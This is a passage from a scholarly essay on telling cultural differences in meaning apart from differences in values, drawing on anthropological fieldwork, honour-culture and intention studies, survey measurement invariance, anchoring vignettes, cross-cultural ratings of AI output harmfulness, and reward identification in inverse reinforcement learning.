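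Brandt had seen part of the problem in his 1967 article, where he asks whether theft is the same thing in societies with different property systems, or incest the same thing in societies that count kin differently. An interviewer can try to exclude such differences by asking about an abstract case, but then people may not understand the question. Some of the Hopi remarked on the "hard questions" he asked them.

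The encyclopedia article makes two replies to Moody-Adams. First, she is too pessimistic, because careful observation and interviews can teach people a good deal about other cultures. Second, if she were right, the difficulty would apply equally to those who claim that communities would agree if they understood an act alike, since they could never establish that two communities understood it alike. Duncker, for example, had to know what lending meant in biblical times before he could say that its meaning had changed.

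The second reply shows only that Moody-Adams's argument does not support shared values, and it does not support Brandt either. But the first reply is convincing, because certainty is too high a standard. No observer can be certain that the Hopi and their neighbours saw the birds in the same way, just as a doctor cannot be certain that a patient has no rare disease. Both can still learn enough to judge one explanation much more likely than another.

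### Insults in the American North and South

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008) argued that some moral disagreements would remain even if people agreed on the facts. Many philosophers who believe in objective moral facts claim that fully informed, rational and impartial people would mostly agree, and Doris and Plakias wanted to test this claim. Their main examples included studies by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen (1996) of white men in the American North and South.

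Nisbett and Cohen argued that the American South still has a "culture of honor" that requires a man to answer an insult, with violence if necessary. In one study they wrote to employers across the country in the name of a 27-year-old job applicant. In some letters he admitted to a manslaughter conviction for killing a man in a fight, after the man had claimed in front of a crowded bar to be sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. In others he admitted to stealing a car when his family needed money. In the 112 replies they analysed, southern employers were significantly more sympathetic than northern ones about the killing. The two groups responded alike to the theft, so southerners were not simply kinder to people with criminal records.

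In a second study, a man working for the researchers bumped into some students in a corridor and swore at them. The stress hormone cortisol rose by about 85 percent in southerners who were insulted and by about 40 percent in southerners who were not. In northerners, it rose by 35 to 40 percent whether or not they were insulted.

Doris and Plakias argued that no disagreement about the facts could explain such results. Northerners and southerners agree about what counts as an insult and do not seem to differ in any relevant religious beliefs. Some critics replied that southerners might only be more willing to forgive violence, or might disapprove of it less strongly. This objection matters in a debate about whether the two groups accept different moral principles, but it matters less to an observer who wants to know how much people value something, since a difference in degree is still a difference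 in value.

A more serious problem for her is that northerners and southerners may agree that a remark is an insult without agreeing about what an insult is. Nisbett and Cohen themselves explain that, in a culture of honour, an insult implies that a man is weak enough to bully. Where herders had to protect their own animals from thieves, that reputation put a man in danger. A southerner may therefore hear a challenge he has to answer where a northerner hears bad manners, in which case part of the difference between them is in meaning.

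### A crime the magistrate did not commit

Doris and Plakias discuss another study, in which researchers asked directly about factual beliefs. According to Fitzpatrick (2014), in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, Kaiping Peng and colleagues gave Chinese students and American students of European descent the same story. After a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence, a mob will riot and kill many people unless the authorities punish someone at once. The authorities do not know who the murderer is, so they frame an innocent man.

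The American students tended to say that the authorities had done the wrong thing, while the Chinese students tended to say they had done the right thing. The researchers found no significant differences between the groups' answers to questions about the facts, including whether the innocent man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused suffering.

This is a better test than assuming both groups believe the same things, but the factual questions covered only what would happen, not what the authorities' act counted as. The Chinese students also tended to hold the townspeople responsible for the innocent man's punishment. They may have seen the authorities as giving in to a threat, while the Americans may have seen them as choosing to punish an innocent man. Researchers could test this by asking students who had punished the man, then comparing Chinese and American students who gave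 the same answer.

Fitzpatrick draws a different conclusion from the same detail. If the Chinese students blamed the townspeople, they probably thought something bad had been done to the innocent man. Both groups would then care about individual liberty and public peace but balance them differently. This is still a difference in values, though smaller than the students' verdicts suggest.

### Judging accidents in ten societies

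Researchers have compared moral judgements more systematically by asking how much it matters whether someone did harm on purpose. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) studied eight small-scale societies, including the Hadza of Tanzania, Himba herders in southern Africa, and villagers on the Fijian island of Yasawa. For comparison, they included Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a European farming community.

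Participants heard short stories and judged the people in them. In one set, a man took someone else's bag, poisoned a well, hit someone or ate forbidden food, either deliberately or by accident. In each story of the other set, a man struck another man for a different reason, such as to defend himself, to clear the way to a dangerous fire, or because he falsely believed someone was attacking his son.

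Clark Barrett told a reporter for Live Science's *Right or Wrong?* that, in all ten societies combined, people judged deliberate acts about five times as severely as accidental ones. Intention mattered most to people in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa and much less to the Hadza, the Himba and the people of Yasawa. Participants in Los Angeles almost completely excused someone who had made a reasonable mistake, but those in some other societies judged a man who poisoned a well by mistake nearly or exactly as bad as one who did it knowingly.

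Barrett and colleagues suggest that the Western pattern may reflect fairly recent cultural norms rather than a fixed feature of human moral judgement. On this interpretation, societies give different weight to the same intentions. That would be a large difference in values, since the stories stated what each man knew and intended.

In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) later argued against the idea that some societies simply care less about intentions. They point out that every society in the study accepted some reasons for hitting someone, such as self-defence, as excuses. They also report that differences between societies in how much weight they gave intention overall accounted for no more of the variation in judgements than differences between the stories in how much intention mattered. Differences between societies in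 how severely they judged particular kinds of act accounted for about twice as much. This last figure is less relevant than they suggest, because it measures how bad people think theft is compared with, say, breaking a food taboo, whether or not the act was deliberate.

Their explanation of the well story is more useful for separating meaning from value. People who depend on scarce water may think that putting any substance in a shared well is inherently dangerous. They would then see the man as careless, while people in Los Angeles see an innocent mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone uses the same rule:

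blame = 6 × malice + 4 × carelessness

where malice and carelessness are each either 0 or 1. In both places, a deliberate poisoner scores 1 on both and receives 10 points of blame. In Los Angeles the man who made a mistake scores 0 on both and receives none. In a dry village he scores 1 for carelessness and receives 4. The two communities use the same weights but reach different judgements.

The results would be the same if villagers instead thought the man had been perfectly careful but gave 4 points of blame for the harm itself. The experimenter could tell these explanations apart by adding that the man had tested the substance and that a merchant had switched the labels. If the villagers' blame fell to zero, the difference would be in what they had counted as careless. If it stayed at 4, they would be blaming him for something people in Los Angeles do not blame anyone for.

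People may also differ in what they think a judgement is for. Barrett and Saxe note that Americans, too, think accident victims should receive compensation. Someone in a small community who says that a man should pay for an accident may be thinking of how to restore peace between two families, without considering him as wicked as someone who did the same thing on purpose. In a re-analysis, Curtin and colleagues (2020) found that people in societies with tighter kinship ties excused mistakes and accidents less. That fits either explanation, since close kinship might affect both what people value and how they settle disputes.

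Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found a similar complication in Madagascar. People there say that incest brings disaster on the whole community even if the couple did not know they were related, but in other cases they distinguish accidents from deliberate harm. According to Barrett and Saxe, someone who accidentally breaks a neighbour's bucket apologises and replaces it, while someone who breaks it deliberately faces a village assembly and a punitive fine. Astuti and Bloch argue that people who think about incest are considering both who is to blame and what would become of society if such things happened. Their answers about incest therefore do not show that they ignore intention when blaming someone.

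### Directing people's attention to thoughts

Rita McNamara and colleagues (2019) investigated why indigenous Fijians, or iTaukei, on Yasawa give less weight to intention. In parts of the Pacific, people say it is impossible or improper to guess what is in someone else's mind. The researchers compared the iTaukei with Fijians of Indian descent and with North Americans, using stories about accidental harm, deliberate harm and failed attempts at harm. Barrett and Saxe report that the iTaukei judged accidental harm more severely than the other groups did.

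The researchers also directed participants' attention to either a character's thoughts or the character's actions. Focusing on thoughts affected the iTaukei more than the other participants. This may be because the iTaukei do not ordinarily consider people's thoughts when judging their actions, whereas the other participants do so without prompting.

If this is right, part of the difference lies in what people notice, as with the drivers who overlook ice. Once they think about intentions, the iTaukei may care about bad ones as much as North Americans do. An observer who looked only at their unprompted judgements would then underestimate how much intention matters to them.

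But the experiment does not rule out a difference in value. Directing participants' attention to thoughts might have made thoughts seem more important for a while, or they might have taken it as a hint about what the researchers wanted. Someone who believes it is rude to guess at other people's thoughts may also have a good reason to ignore them, even though she could easily consider them. That belief is moral, so her inattention could itself result from a difference in value.

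To separate these possibilities, researchers could ask participants what each character was thinking before asking for a judgement. If the iTaukei and the North Americans gave the same answers but still judged accidents differently, a lack of attention would not explain the difference, but a belief that one should not use knowledge of someone's thoughts against them might explain it.

### How hard an observer has to look

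An observer who finds no difference in meaning may simply have failed to notice one. How much her failure tells her depends on how likely she would have been to find a difference if it existed. Suppose she starts by giving a probability p to the explanation that people see the act differently, and 1 − p to the explanation that they value it differently. Her search would uncover a difference in meaning with probability d if there were one, and would never report one that did not exist. If she finds nothing, Bayes' rule gives

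P(meaning | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

Someone who follows Duncker might start at p = 0.8. The result then depends on the quality of the search.

| Chance that the search would find a difference in meaning | Probability of a difference in meaning after finding none | Probability of a difference in value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 67% | 33% |
| 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 29% | 71% |

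If someone starts with probability p that a disagreement comes from a difference in meaning, and a search with probability d of detecting such a difference finds none, a difference in values becomes the better explanation when d is greater than 2 − 1/p. Someone who starts at 80 percent would need a search with more than a 75 percent chance of detecting a difference in meaning, and someone who starts at 95 percent would need about a 95 percent chance. People who start with different views of human nature can therefore draw different conclusions from the same fieldwork. This calculation leaves out mixtures of the two explanations.

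The observer can estimate d by trying her methods on customs whose meaning she already knows. Interviews would probably reveal that people kill their aged parents for the sake of the afterlife, because people who do this can say why. Interviews would be less likely to reveal what people count as carelessness around a well, since few people need to state such a standard. Repeating the interviews would not help much, because she would miss the same things if she asked the same questions.

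An observer does better to combine methods that fail in different ways. Besides asking about beliefs, she can see how people judge similar acts, and can vary the feature she suspects makes the difference. People who grew up in both communities may notice distinctions that neither community puts into words. If three methods each had an even chance of finding a difference in meaning, and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would find it would be 87.5 percent. An observer who initially put the probability of a difference in meaning at 80 percent, and found none with any of the three methods, would then lower it to one in three.

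She should also look for positive evidence of a difference in value. If the Hopi cared less than their neighbours about animal suffering in general, this should also have affected how they hunted and treated dogs. Likewise, someone who claims a difference in meaning has to show that it explains the disagreement. If people approve of killing their parents because of a belief about the afterlife, those who lose the belief should stop approving.

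Brandt's interviews were a good way to find out what the Hopi believed about pain and the afterlife. But to persuade someone who started at 80 percent, the interviews would have needed more than a 75 percent chance of uncovering any relevant difference in meaning, including one the Hopi had never put into words. Interviews alone are unlikely to be that reliable.

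## How surveys separate the reading of a question from the answer to it

Brandt could question the Hopi at length about birds and the afterlife. Survey researchers usually have a few minutes with each of several thousand people, so they have to work out mostly from the answers whether people in different places understand the questions the same way.

People often interpret the same survey question differently. Amartya Sen pointed out that people in Kerala live longer than people in any other Indian state but report by far the most illness. People in states such as Bihar, where lives are shorter and medical care is poor, report the least. Americans report even more illness than people in Kerala. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, use this example to show how badly answers can mislead when people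 have different standards for what they report.

### What an average answer consists of

Survey researchers often assume that a value nobody can observe directly, such as concern for strangers, affects how people answer several questions. In this *factor model*, a community's average answer to each question is

mean answer = intercept + loading × mean value

The loading is how much the answer rises when the value rises by one unit. The intercept is the average answer people would give if the value were zero. It reflects how they read the question, including what they take its words to mean and how readily they choose high numbers. Two communities with the same values can give different answers because their intercepts differ.

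Researchers call questions *invariant* when they work the same way in both communities, and they distinguish three levels of invariance, each of which includes the one before it.

| Level | What the communities share | What researchers can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions go with which value | Whether people's answers form the same groups |
| Metric | The loadings as well | How strongly the value is linked to other things, such as age or donations |
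| Scalar | The intercepts as well | The average value in each community |

Questions with metric but not scalar invariance are like Celsius and Kelvin thermometers. A rise of ten degrees is the same on both, but a reading of 20 is a different temperature on each.

To test for scalar invariance, researchers fit the model twice, once with separate intercepts for each community and once with the same intercepts for both. If the second version fits the answers much worse, they conclude that the intercepts differ.

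### Two questions and no anchor

Suppose people in A and B rate their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5. The first is "People should help strangers" and the second is "I would lend money to someone I had just met." Both have a loading of 1 on concern for strangers. The average answer to the first is 0.6 higher in A than in B, and the average answers to the second are equal. Subtracting B's equations from A's gives

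0.6 = difference in first intercepts + difference in values

0 = difference in second intercepts + difference in values

There are two equations and three unknowns, so many solutions fit.

| Assumption | Difference in values (A − B) | Difference in first intercepts | Difference in second intercepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first statement is the anchor | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| The second statement is the anchor | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
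| The differences in reading cancel out | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

If the first statement is the anchor, people in A care more about strangers but read the second statement differently. Perhaps loans in A are rarely repaid, so people there are less willing to lend than equally caring people in B. If the second statement is the anchor, the two communities care equally but read the first statement differently. Perhaps "strangers" in A includes people from the next village, whom everyone there is happy to help. As with the gift, asking more people would not show which explanation is right.

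More questions would help if both communities read most of them the same way. If A scored 0.6 higher on nine questions and the same as B on the tenth, a researcher would suspect the tenth. But people in A might choose higher numbers on every question out of politeness. A would then score higher by the same amount on all ten, and the answers would pass the test for scalar invariance even if the two communities had the same values. The test compares questions with one another, so it can detect a question that differs from the rest but not a shift that affects them all equally.

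Some researchers ask experts to choose questions that people everywhere read alike. King and colleagues object that this doesn't explain how the experts know. Other researchers compare each question in turn with the average of the rest. King and colleagues consider this inconsistent because it treats every question as suspect while also using it to judge the others.

### Rating imaginary people

King and colleagues proposed a different kind of anchor. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to deal with issues that interested them, with five possible answers from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". People then answered the same question about five imaginary characters who lacked clean drinking water. Alison, for example, supports an opposition candidate who has promised to help and will probably win. Moses cannot vote, thinks nobody in government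 cares, and suffers in silence.

Researchers call these short descriptions *anchoring vignettes*. Since Moses has equally little say whoever reads about him, differences in how people rate him should show how they use the five answers. In a simplified version of the method, Moses has a score of 0 and Alison a score of 1, and a respondent's corrected score is

(own rating − rating of Moses) / (rating of Alison − rating of Moses)

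Suppose one woman rates herself 3, Moses 2 and Alison 5, which gives her a corrected score of 1/3. Another rates herself 2, Moses 1 and Alison 3, which gives her a corrected score of 1/2. The second woman rated herself lower but has more say by this measure.

The researchers surveyed 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 people in three Mexican ones. Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out of office, while people in China had no comparable power. Yet the Chinese respondents reported having more say, averaging 0.67 standard deviations above the Mexicans after allowing for age, sex and education. When the researchers used the vignettes to correct the answers, the Chinese average was 0.36 standard deviations below the Mexican one. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents had rated themselves below Moses. They reported more say than the Mexicans because they needed less of it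 to call it "a little" or "some".

The method depends on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means that people use the answers the same way for themselves and for the characters. It would fail if people applied a stricter standard to saying that they had "a lot of say" than to saying that a character did. *Vignette equivalence* means that everyone understands a character's situation the same way, apart from random error. It would fail if some people thought of "say" as influence through elections and others as influence through personal connections.

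Some Chinese respondents may have been afraid to admit that they had no say but willing to say that Moses had none. This would violate response consistency, but it would have made the corrected Chinese scores too high, so it cannot explain why those scores fell below the Mexican ones. It would be a more serious problem if respondents in the two countries understood "say" differently. King and colleagues acknowledge that their method corrects for differences in how people use the answer choices but not in how they understand the question.

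When survey questions about health were tested in sub-Saharan Africa, some people thought that anyone who would even consider running 20 kilometres must be peculiar or mentally ill. They therefore judged such a runner less healthy than someone who could run only five. Using the runner as an anchor for good health would have made the comparison between countries worse.

The same could happen with the gift. A researcher might describe a character called Tom, who cannot sleep until he has returned a favour, and ask people in A and B how much Tom minds owing favours and how much they mind it themselves. The researcher could use the ratings of Tom to correct for a habit of choosing high numbers. But if people in A thought Tom was ill, and people in B thought he just hated debts, Tom would not be a good anchor. Even a good anchor would not show whether, in A, accepting a gift creates a debt.

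### Checking the vignettes against other evidence

King and colleagues also tested vignettes on eyesight, which they could measure independently. They asked people in China and Slovakia how much difficulty they had recognising someone across a road, and gave half of them an eye chart test. The Chinese respondents did clearly worse on the chart. Their raw answers were almost the same as the Slovaks', but after correction with the vignettes, the answers put the Chinese respondents' vision 0.46 standard deviations lower.

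*Comparing Incomparable Survey Responses* (King and Wand 2007) later presented methods for evaluating and choosing vignettes. Tests of the two assumptions have had mixed results. Arthur van Soest and colleagues (2011) asked Irish students to rate their own drinking and to report how much they drank. Correcting the ratings with vignettes brought them closer to the reported amounts. But Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues (2011) rejected both assumptions when they studied how older people in England rated their memory and mobility. With a less demanding test, they did not reject response consistency for memory.

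Checks like these are much harder for values, because no test measures them the way an eye chart measures eyesight. A researcher could compare what people say about owing with how often they accept gifts, but would then need to know what accepting a gift means to them.

### How often large value surveys fail the test

Scalar invariance often fails when researchers compare many countries. The failure rate depends on which value is measured, which countries are compared and how strict the test is.

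The World Values Survey has asked people in about a hundred countries about religion, divorce, trust and other subjects. Political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used the answers to place countries on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from "survival" to "self-expression" values. José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested scales of this kind and concluded that researchers could not safely use them to compare the full range of countries. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, reports that he could not complete his own test of the self-expression index because the countries differed so much that his models did not converge on an estimate.

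The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's surveys of ten basic values, such as security and benevolence, have done somewhat better. Eldad Davidov, Peter Schmidt and Schwartz (2008) tested a short version in 20 countries that took part in the European Social Survey. They found metric but not scalar invariance, and had to merge some values that the answers did not clearly separate. A researcher could therefore compare how closely valuing security goes with opposing immigration in Poland and in Portugal, but could not tell whether Poles value security more than the Portuguese do.

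Welzel thinks researchers worry too much about these failures. In *Non-invariance?* (2023), he, Brunkert and colleagues argue that a main cause is arithmetic rather than culture. Answer scales have a lowest and a highest point, so when a country's average is near one end, its answers have little room to vary.

If half the people in one country say yes to each of two questions, the correlation between their answers can be anything up to 1. If 98 percent of people in another country say yes to the first question and half say yes to the second, the correlation cannot exceed about 0.14, because so few people say no to the first. A test may then indicate that the questions work differently in the two countries even if everyone reads them the same way.

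Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that several of these arguments are wrong. One dispute is about what an index of values is. In the factor model, a value causes the answers, as a fever causes a high temperature and shivering. Welzel and colleagues instead treat the answers as parts that make up the value, as ten events make up a decathlon score. These parts need not correlate in the same way everywhere. Meuleman and colleagues say that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical justification for treating values this way. They also point out that there are factor models designed for answers in a few ordered categories. Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023), in *Against the Mainstream*, maintain that the failures result from the scales' end points, and offer a mathematical proof and an example.

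Even if they are right about the cause, treating an index like a decathlon score doesn't make its questions comparable. Judges can add up ten events because a metre is the same length in every stadium. If "divorce" means a court order in one country and abandoning one's children in another, adding up the answers doesn't remove that difference in meaning.

Welzel would rather judge an index by whether it relates to other things as expected. His reply, published in Rudnev's *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), contrasts these "external linkages" with the "internal coherence" that invariance tests assess. External evidence, such as the eye chart, is useful, but a link with another measure can also come from how people read the questions. If people in richer countries read questions about tolerance more favourably, an index of tolerance would rise with wealth, as many theories predict,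 even if people everywhere were equally tolerant.

An invariance test cannot prove whether people read the questions the same way. Groups might fail it because they use the end points of the scale differently, and the test would miss a shift shared by every question. It is most useful for finding which questions researchers should ask people about.

### Whether raters mean the same by "harmful"

AI developers ask people to rate their models' outputs as harmful, offensive or helpful, and use the ratings to train and test the models. Researchers have often measured how these ratings differ between countries, but have done little to test whether raters in different countries mean the same thing by these words.

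Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 records for safety datasets that included both raters' demographic and cultural backgrounds. Only eight qualified. Four of these contained ratings of AI outputs, and the other four covered material such as social media comments. They grouped raters into cultural zones from Inglehart and Welzel's map of the world. In six of the eight datasets, knowing a rater's zone improved predictions of their ratings even after allowing for demographic characteristics such as age and gender.

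Saakyan and colleagues interpret this as evidence of cultural differences in values. But in their main model, belonging to a zone raises or lowers a rater's scores by the same amount on every item, so the model cannot show whether people in that zone find more things harmful or just give higher scores to the same degree of harm. The zones also come from the World Values Survey scales whose comparability researchers dispute.

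They also looked at individual items, using four broader cultural groups. In most of the datasets they could analyse this way, about 10 percent of items were ones that a single group would probably judge unsafe and the others safe. For most of the graded scales, they counted any score above "completely safe" as unsafe, so a group that often gave a 1 where others gave a 0 would seem more sensitive.

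Differences in how people use the scale probably don't explain the most striking items. One was a comment that called something disgusting and asked how many decades the Roman Catholic Church would take to "wise up". None of the eight raters from countries with secular, self-expression values found it offensive, but all five from countries with traditional, self-expression values did. The five may have cared more about respect for religion. They may also have read the comment as an insult to all Catholics, while the eight read it as a criticism of bishops.

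Researchers can compare countries only if raters in each judge some of the same material. *CuBEs* (2026) recruited at least five people from each of 12 cultures, but gave each culture its own 31 tasks. *CultureConverse* (2026) collected ratings of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from 25 combinations of region and language, with a separate set of 50 conversations for each. Both measured how well raters from the same background agreed with one another. This is a useful check on quality, but three raters in Seoul and three in Manila could agree perfectly within their own groups while the two groups meant different things by "helpful".

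### Giving raters the same definition

One experiment tried to give raters a shared meaning, though it used social media comments rather than AI outputs. In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) had about 4,300 people in 21 countries rate how offensive comments were. Half the raters received a definition of "extremely offensive language" as rude or vulgar language meant to insult someone. The other half relied on their own understanding.

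If differences in meaning caused the regional gaps, a good definition should have reduced them. The F statistic, which compares differences between regions with ordinary variation among raters, fell from 18.95 without the definition to 15.22 with it. Substantial regional differences remained, and a rough calculation suggests that chance could explain the fall.

This is some evidence that different definitions of "offensive" do not fully explain the gaps. But the definition described only the top of the scale, and it used words such as "rude" and "insult" that people may also understand differently. In the earlier example from the American North and South, people could agree that a remark was an insult but disagree about whether it was a challenge or just bad manners.

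In *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), raters could also choose the answer "I do not understand this message". People in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose it about 6 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent in sub-Saharan Africa and in a group of East and Southeast Asian countries. All the comments were in English, so North Americans are unlikely to have understood fewer of them. People elsewhere may have been less willing to admit confusion, or less likely to notice that they had missed something. How often people chose this answer is therefore a poor measure of how well they understood the comments.

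The 2023 study also measured moral values with a questionnaire. People who scored one point above their country's average on concern about harm to others rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. Differences in values could explain this, but someone who tends to choose high numbers would also score higher on both the questionnaire and the ratings. The same tendency could affect the results of *PluriHarms* (2026), in which 100 people rated 150 prompts for harmfulness and completed a values questionnaire. In the 2023 study, individual differences accounted for 39.5 percent of the variation in offensiveness ratings, while country accounted for 2.9 percent and region for 0.7 percent, so even a modest difference in how people use scales could matter when researchers compare countries.

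### Separating the scale from the judgement

Some AI researchers have started to correct for how raters use a scale. *VetScore* (2026), a method for checking answers to veterinary questions, estimated how much potential harm each rater had to see in a claim before giving it a higher score, and adjusted the scores accordingly. This resembles the correction King and colleagues made for China and Mexico, and it also assumes that everyone is judging the same kind of harm.

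Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, made a weaker assumption. They allowed for each rater perceiving harm differently, and asked whether the images a group scored higher were also more likely to be unsafe by some outside standard. The scores of Latino and East Asian raters followed the judgements of trained experts least closely, while the scores of Black raters followed the judgements of the other raters least closely. These were demographic groups, not countries, but the problem is the same as in the two-question example, because the standard chosen as the anchor determines which group seems to diverge.

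Asking raters for their reasons can help show how they read a question. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) asked people how harmful an AI-generated image was to them, how harmful it would be to others, and why. Someone who finds an image harmless to herself but harmful to children may give it the same overall score as someone who is personally offended, and the answers to these questions can show the difference. For *Disability Across Cultures* (2025), 130 disabled people in the United States and 45 in India rated comments about disability and explained their ratings. Researchers can use such explanations to check whether people who gave different scores understood the comment in the same way.

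The instructions can be as ambiguous as the material. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, reviewers disagreed most about examples that were supposed to be harmless. Some thought fictional or toned-down requests still had a harmful purpose. The researchers say these disputes came from both faulty examples and different readings of the instructions. They could not separate the two causes because they had only one or two reviewers per language.

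Sometimes the difference in meaning is obvious. *Mind the Gesture* (2025) tested AI systems on gestures that are acceptable in the United States but offensive in other countries, and found that the systems often recommended these gestures in places where they are offensive. If Americans rate a picture of such a gesture as harmless and people elsewhere rate it as offensive, the two groups may dislike insults equally but disagree about what the gesture means.

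Researchers could test the less obvious cases by having people in several countries rate the same AI outputs, along with a few anchors. An answer that recommends a fatal dose of a common medicine would be a good anchor for "harmful", because people everywhere could agree on what would happen to someone who followed it. An anchor for "offensive" would be harder to find, since whether something offends depends on what people take it to mean.

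## Which assumptions separate meaning from value

An observer needs an anchor to compare the choices of A and B, just as a survey researcher needs one to compare answers. A sceptic will say that any anchor begs the question, because the observer has already decided what the two communities share. To answer this objection, the observer has to state each assumption separately and say what evidence would count against it.

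### Two tests of the gift

The three readings of the gift predict the same responses to ordinary offers, so the observer has to make unusual offers to distinguish them. In B, she could leave the goods at people's doors on behalf of an anonymous giver. If people cannot owe someone they cannot repay, only the goods matter in this case. The goods are worth −1 to people in B on the gain-only reading and +2 on the other two.

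In A, she could announce that anyone who takes the gift must repay it, which separates the two readings that involve debt.

| Reading | Share in B who accept when nobody can be repaid | Share in A who accept when they must repay |
|---|---|---|
| Gain-only | 27% | No prediction |
| Debt-in-B | 88% | 27% |
| Debt-in-both | 88% | 88% |

The gain-only reading makes no prediction for A because it doesn't include a value for owing.

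In the first test, the observer assumes that removing the giver removes the debt and changes nothing else. But people in B might think a gift they can never repay leaves them in debt forever. The Au and Gnau refused generous offers from players they could not identify. People might also suspect the goods are stolen. A low share would therefore be weaker evidence for the gain-only reading than a high share would be against it, since people who dislike the goods have little reason to take them just because the giver is unknown.

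In the second test, she assumes that people in A believe the announcement and that the debt it describes is like the one in B. If she asks only for a bowl of rice in return, people in B might not have minded either.

She can learn more by making three kinds of offer in each community: one that cannot create a debt, the ordinary one, and one with a stated debt. Let g be the value of the goods and w the value of owing. Let d be 1 if an ordinary gift creates a debt and 0 if it doesn't. The log-odds of accepting are then

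no debt possible: g

ordinary offer: g + d × w

stated debt: g + w

and therefore

d = (ordinary − no debt possible) / (stated debt − no debt possible)

On the debt-in-B reading, the three figures are +2, +2 and −1 in A, which gives d = 0. In B they are +2, −1 and −1, which gives d = 1. Multiplying all the figures by the same number leaves d unchanged, so the observer can find out whether gifts create debts even if A and B aren't on a common scale. She still needs a common scale to say which community minds debts more.

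The formula fails if people don't mind owing, because these choices then can't reveal a debt. On the debt-in-both reading, all three figures in A are +2, so d is zero divided by zero.

### Outcomes that people value alike

If the observer assumes that the goods are worth +2 in both communities, she rules out the gain-only reading and does not need the anonymous offers.

Researchers can also infer what people believe from their choices by assuming what they want. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which Anderson and colleagues (2025) assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some further assumptions about the form of the servers' beliefs, the researchers could infer from the direction of serves how players thought each choice affected their chances of winning. It is reasonable to assume that professionals want to win,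 but there is no comparable rule about what people want from a gift.

Economists often fix the reward for one action, called the anchor action, in each situation. In a standard model of bus maintenance, this action is replacing the engine, whose cost the researcher already knows. Kang proves that if the observer also knows what each action leads to and how people discount the future, people's choices determine all the other rewards. How often people choose each action shows how much better or worse it is than the anchor. The observer can then use the anchor's known reward to calculate what each situation is worth and to separate an action's immediate reward from its expected consequences.

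Kang calls the assumption "a normalization, not a restriction", while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both are right. The anchor does not restrict which choices the model can explain, because some set of rewards will fit any pattern of choices. But if the anchor is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong too. If people in B hate being in debt, an observer who fixes the reward for being in debt at 0 will conclude that they dislike taking, and will wrongly predict the effect of a law cancelling debts.

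Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that many methods tacitly assume people are short-sighted. That assumption would lead to the same mistake in B, because someone who ignored the future could refuse only because of something she disliked at the time.

The gift example has tacitly assumed that refusing counts as 0 in both communities. Suppose instead that refusing a stranger's gift is an insult in A but not in B, and that people in both places value the goods at −1 and insulting someone at −3. The value of accepting minus the value of refusing is then −1 − (−3) = +2 in A and −1 − 0 = −1 in B. This fourth reading fits the original percentages as well as the other three, and it explains them by a difference in what refusing means.

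The observer can test it by leaving goods at doors in A too. Nobody is insulted if a parcel stays on the step, so acceptance should fall from 88 to 27 percent. Refusing a gift is a poor anchor because it can insult the giver. Rawat and Rust give a better one, since readers who stop reading a story don't offend anybody. It comes from a study of serialised fiction by Lee and colleagues (2026), who assumed that readers who give up on a story get nothing more from it.

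The observer could check the assumption about the goods by selling them in both communities, since a buyer who pays in full owes nothing. If people in B bought them as readily as people in A, at prices equally affordable to both, the gain-only reading would be hard to defend. But she would have to judge what counts as equally affordable, and people who carry everything they own might buy less because they have no room for more.

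### Actions that mean the same

An observer can instead look for an act that has the same meaning in both communities. If courts in A and B enforce written loans in the same way, signing for a loan creates a debt in both places, whether or not accepting a gift does. Suppose 60 percent of people in A and 20 percent in B take a loan on the same terms, so the log-odds of borrowing are about +0.4 and −1.4. If people in both places also need the money equally and expect the same treatment from lenders, the difference comes from their values.

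She would learn from this how people feel about debts, but not whether a gift creates one. The act may also have a second meaning that she has missed. If only ruined families in B borrow in writing, neighbours there will infer from a signature that the signer is ruined. People in B might then refuse loans because they fear disgrace, even if they mind debts no more than people in A.

She can look for such extra meanings in what people do before and after they sign. In both communities, borrowers may repay when they can, and their heirs may inherit the debt. If borrowers in B also travel to another town to sign, or lie to their relatives about the loan, it probably means something more there. She could then look for a less public kind of loan and see whether the gap between A and B narrows.

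### Changes that affect only the meaning

Both tests of the gift require that the meaning of accepting it changes while how much people like the goods or mind debts stays the same. This requirement was also hard to meet in the experiments with renamed games, because a new name can remind players of values as well as change how they see the game.

Researchers can check whether a change affected only meaning by measuring the values again afterward. Suppose a respected elder in B announces that a certain gift creates no debt, and acceptance rises from 27 to 88 percent. If the announcement also made the goods seem more desirable, more people should now buy them in a shop. If sales stay the same, the announcement probably changed only what people believe about the debt.

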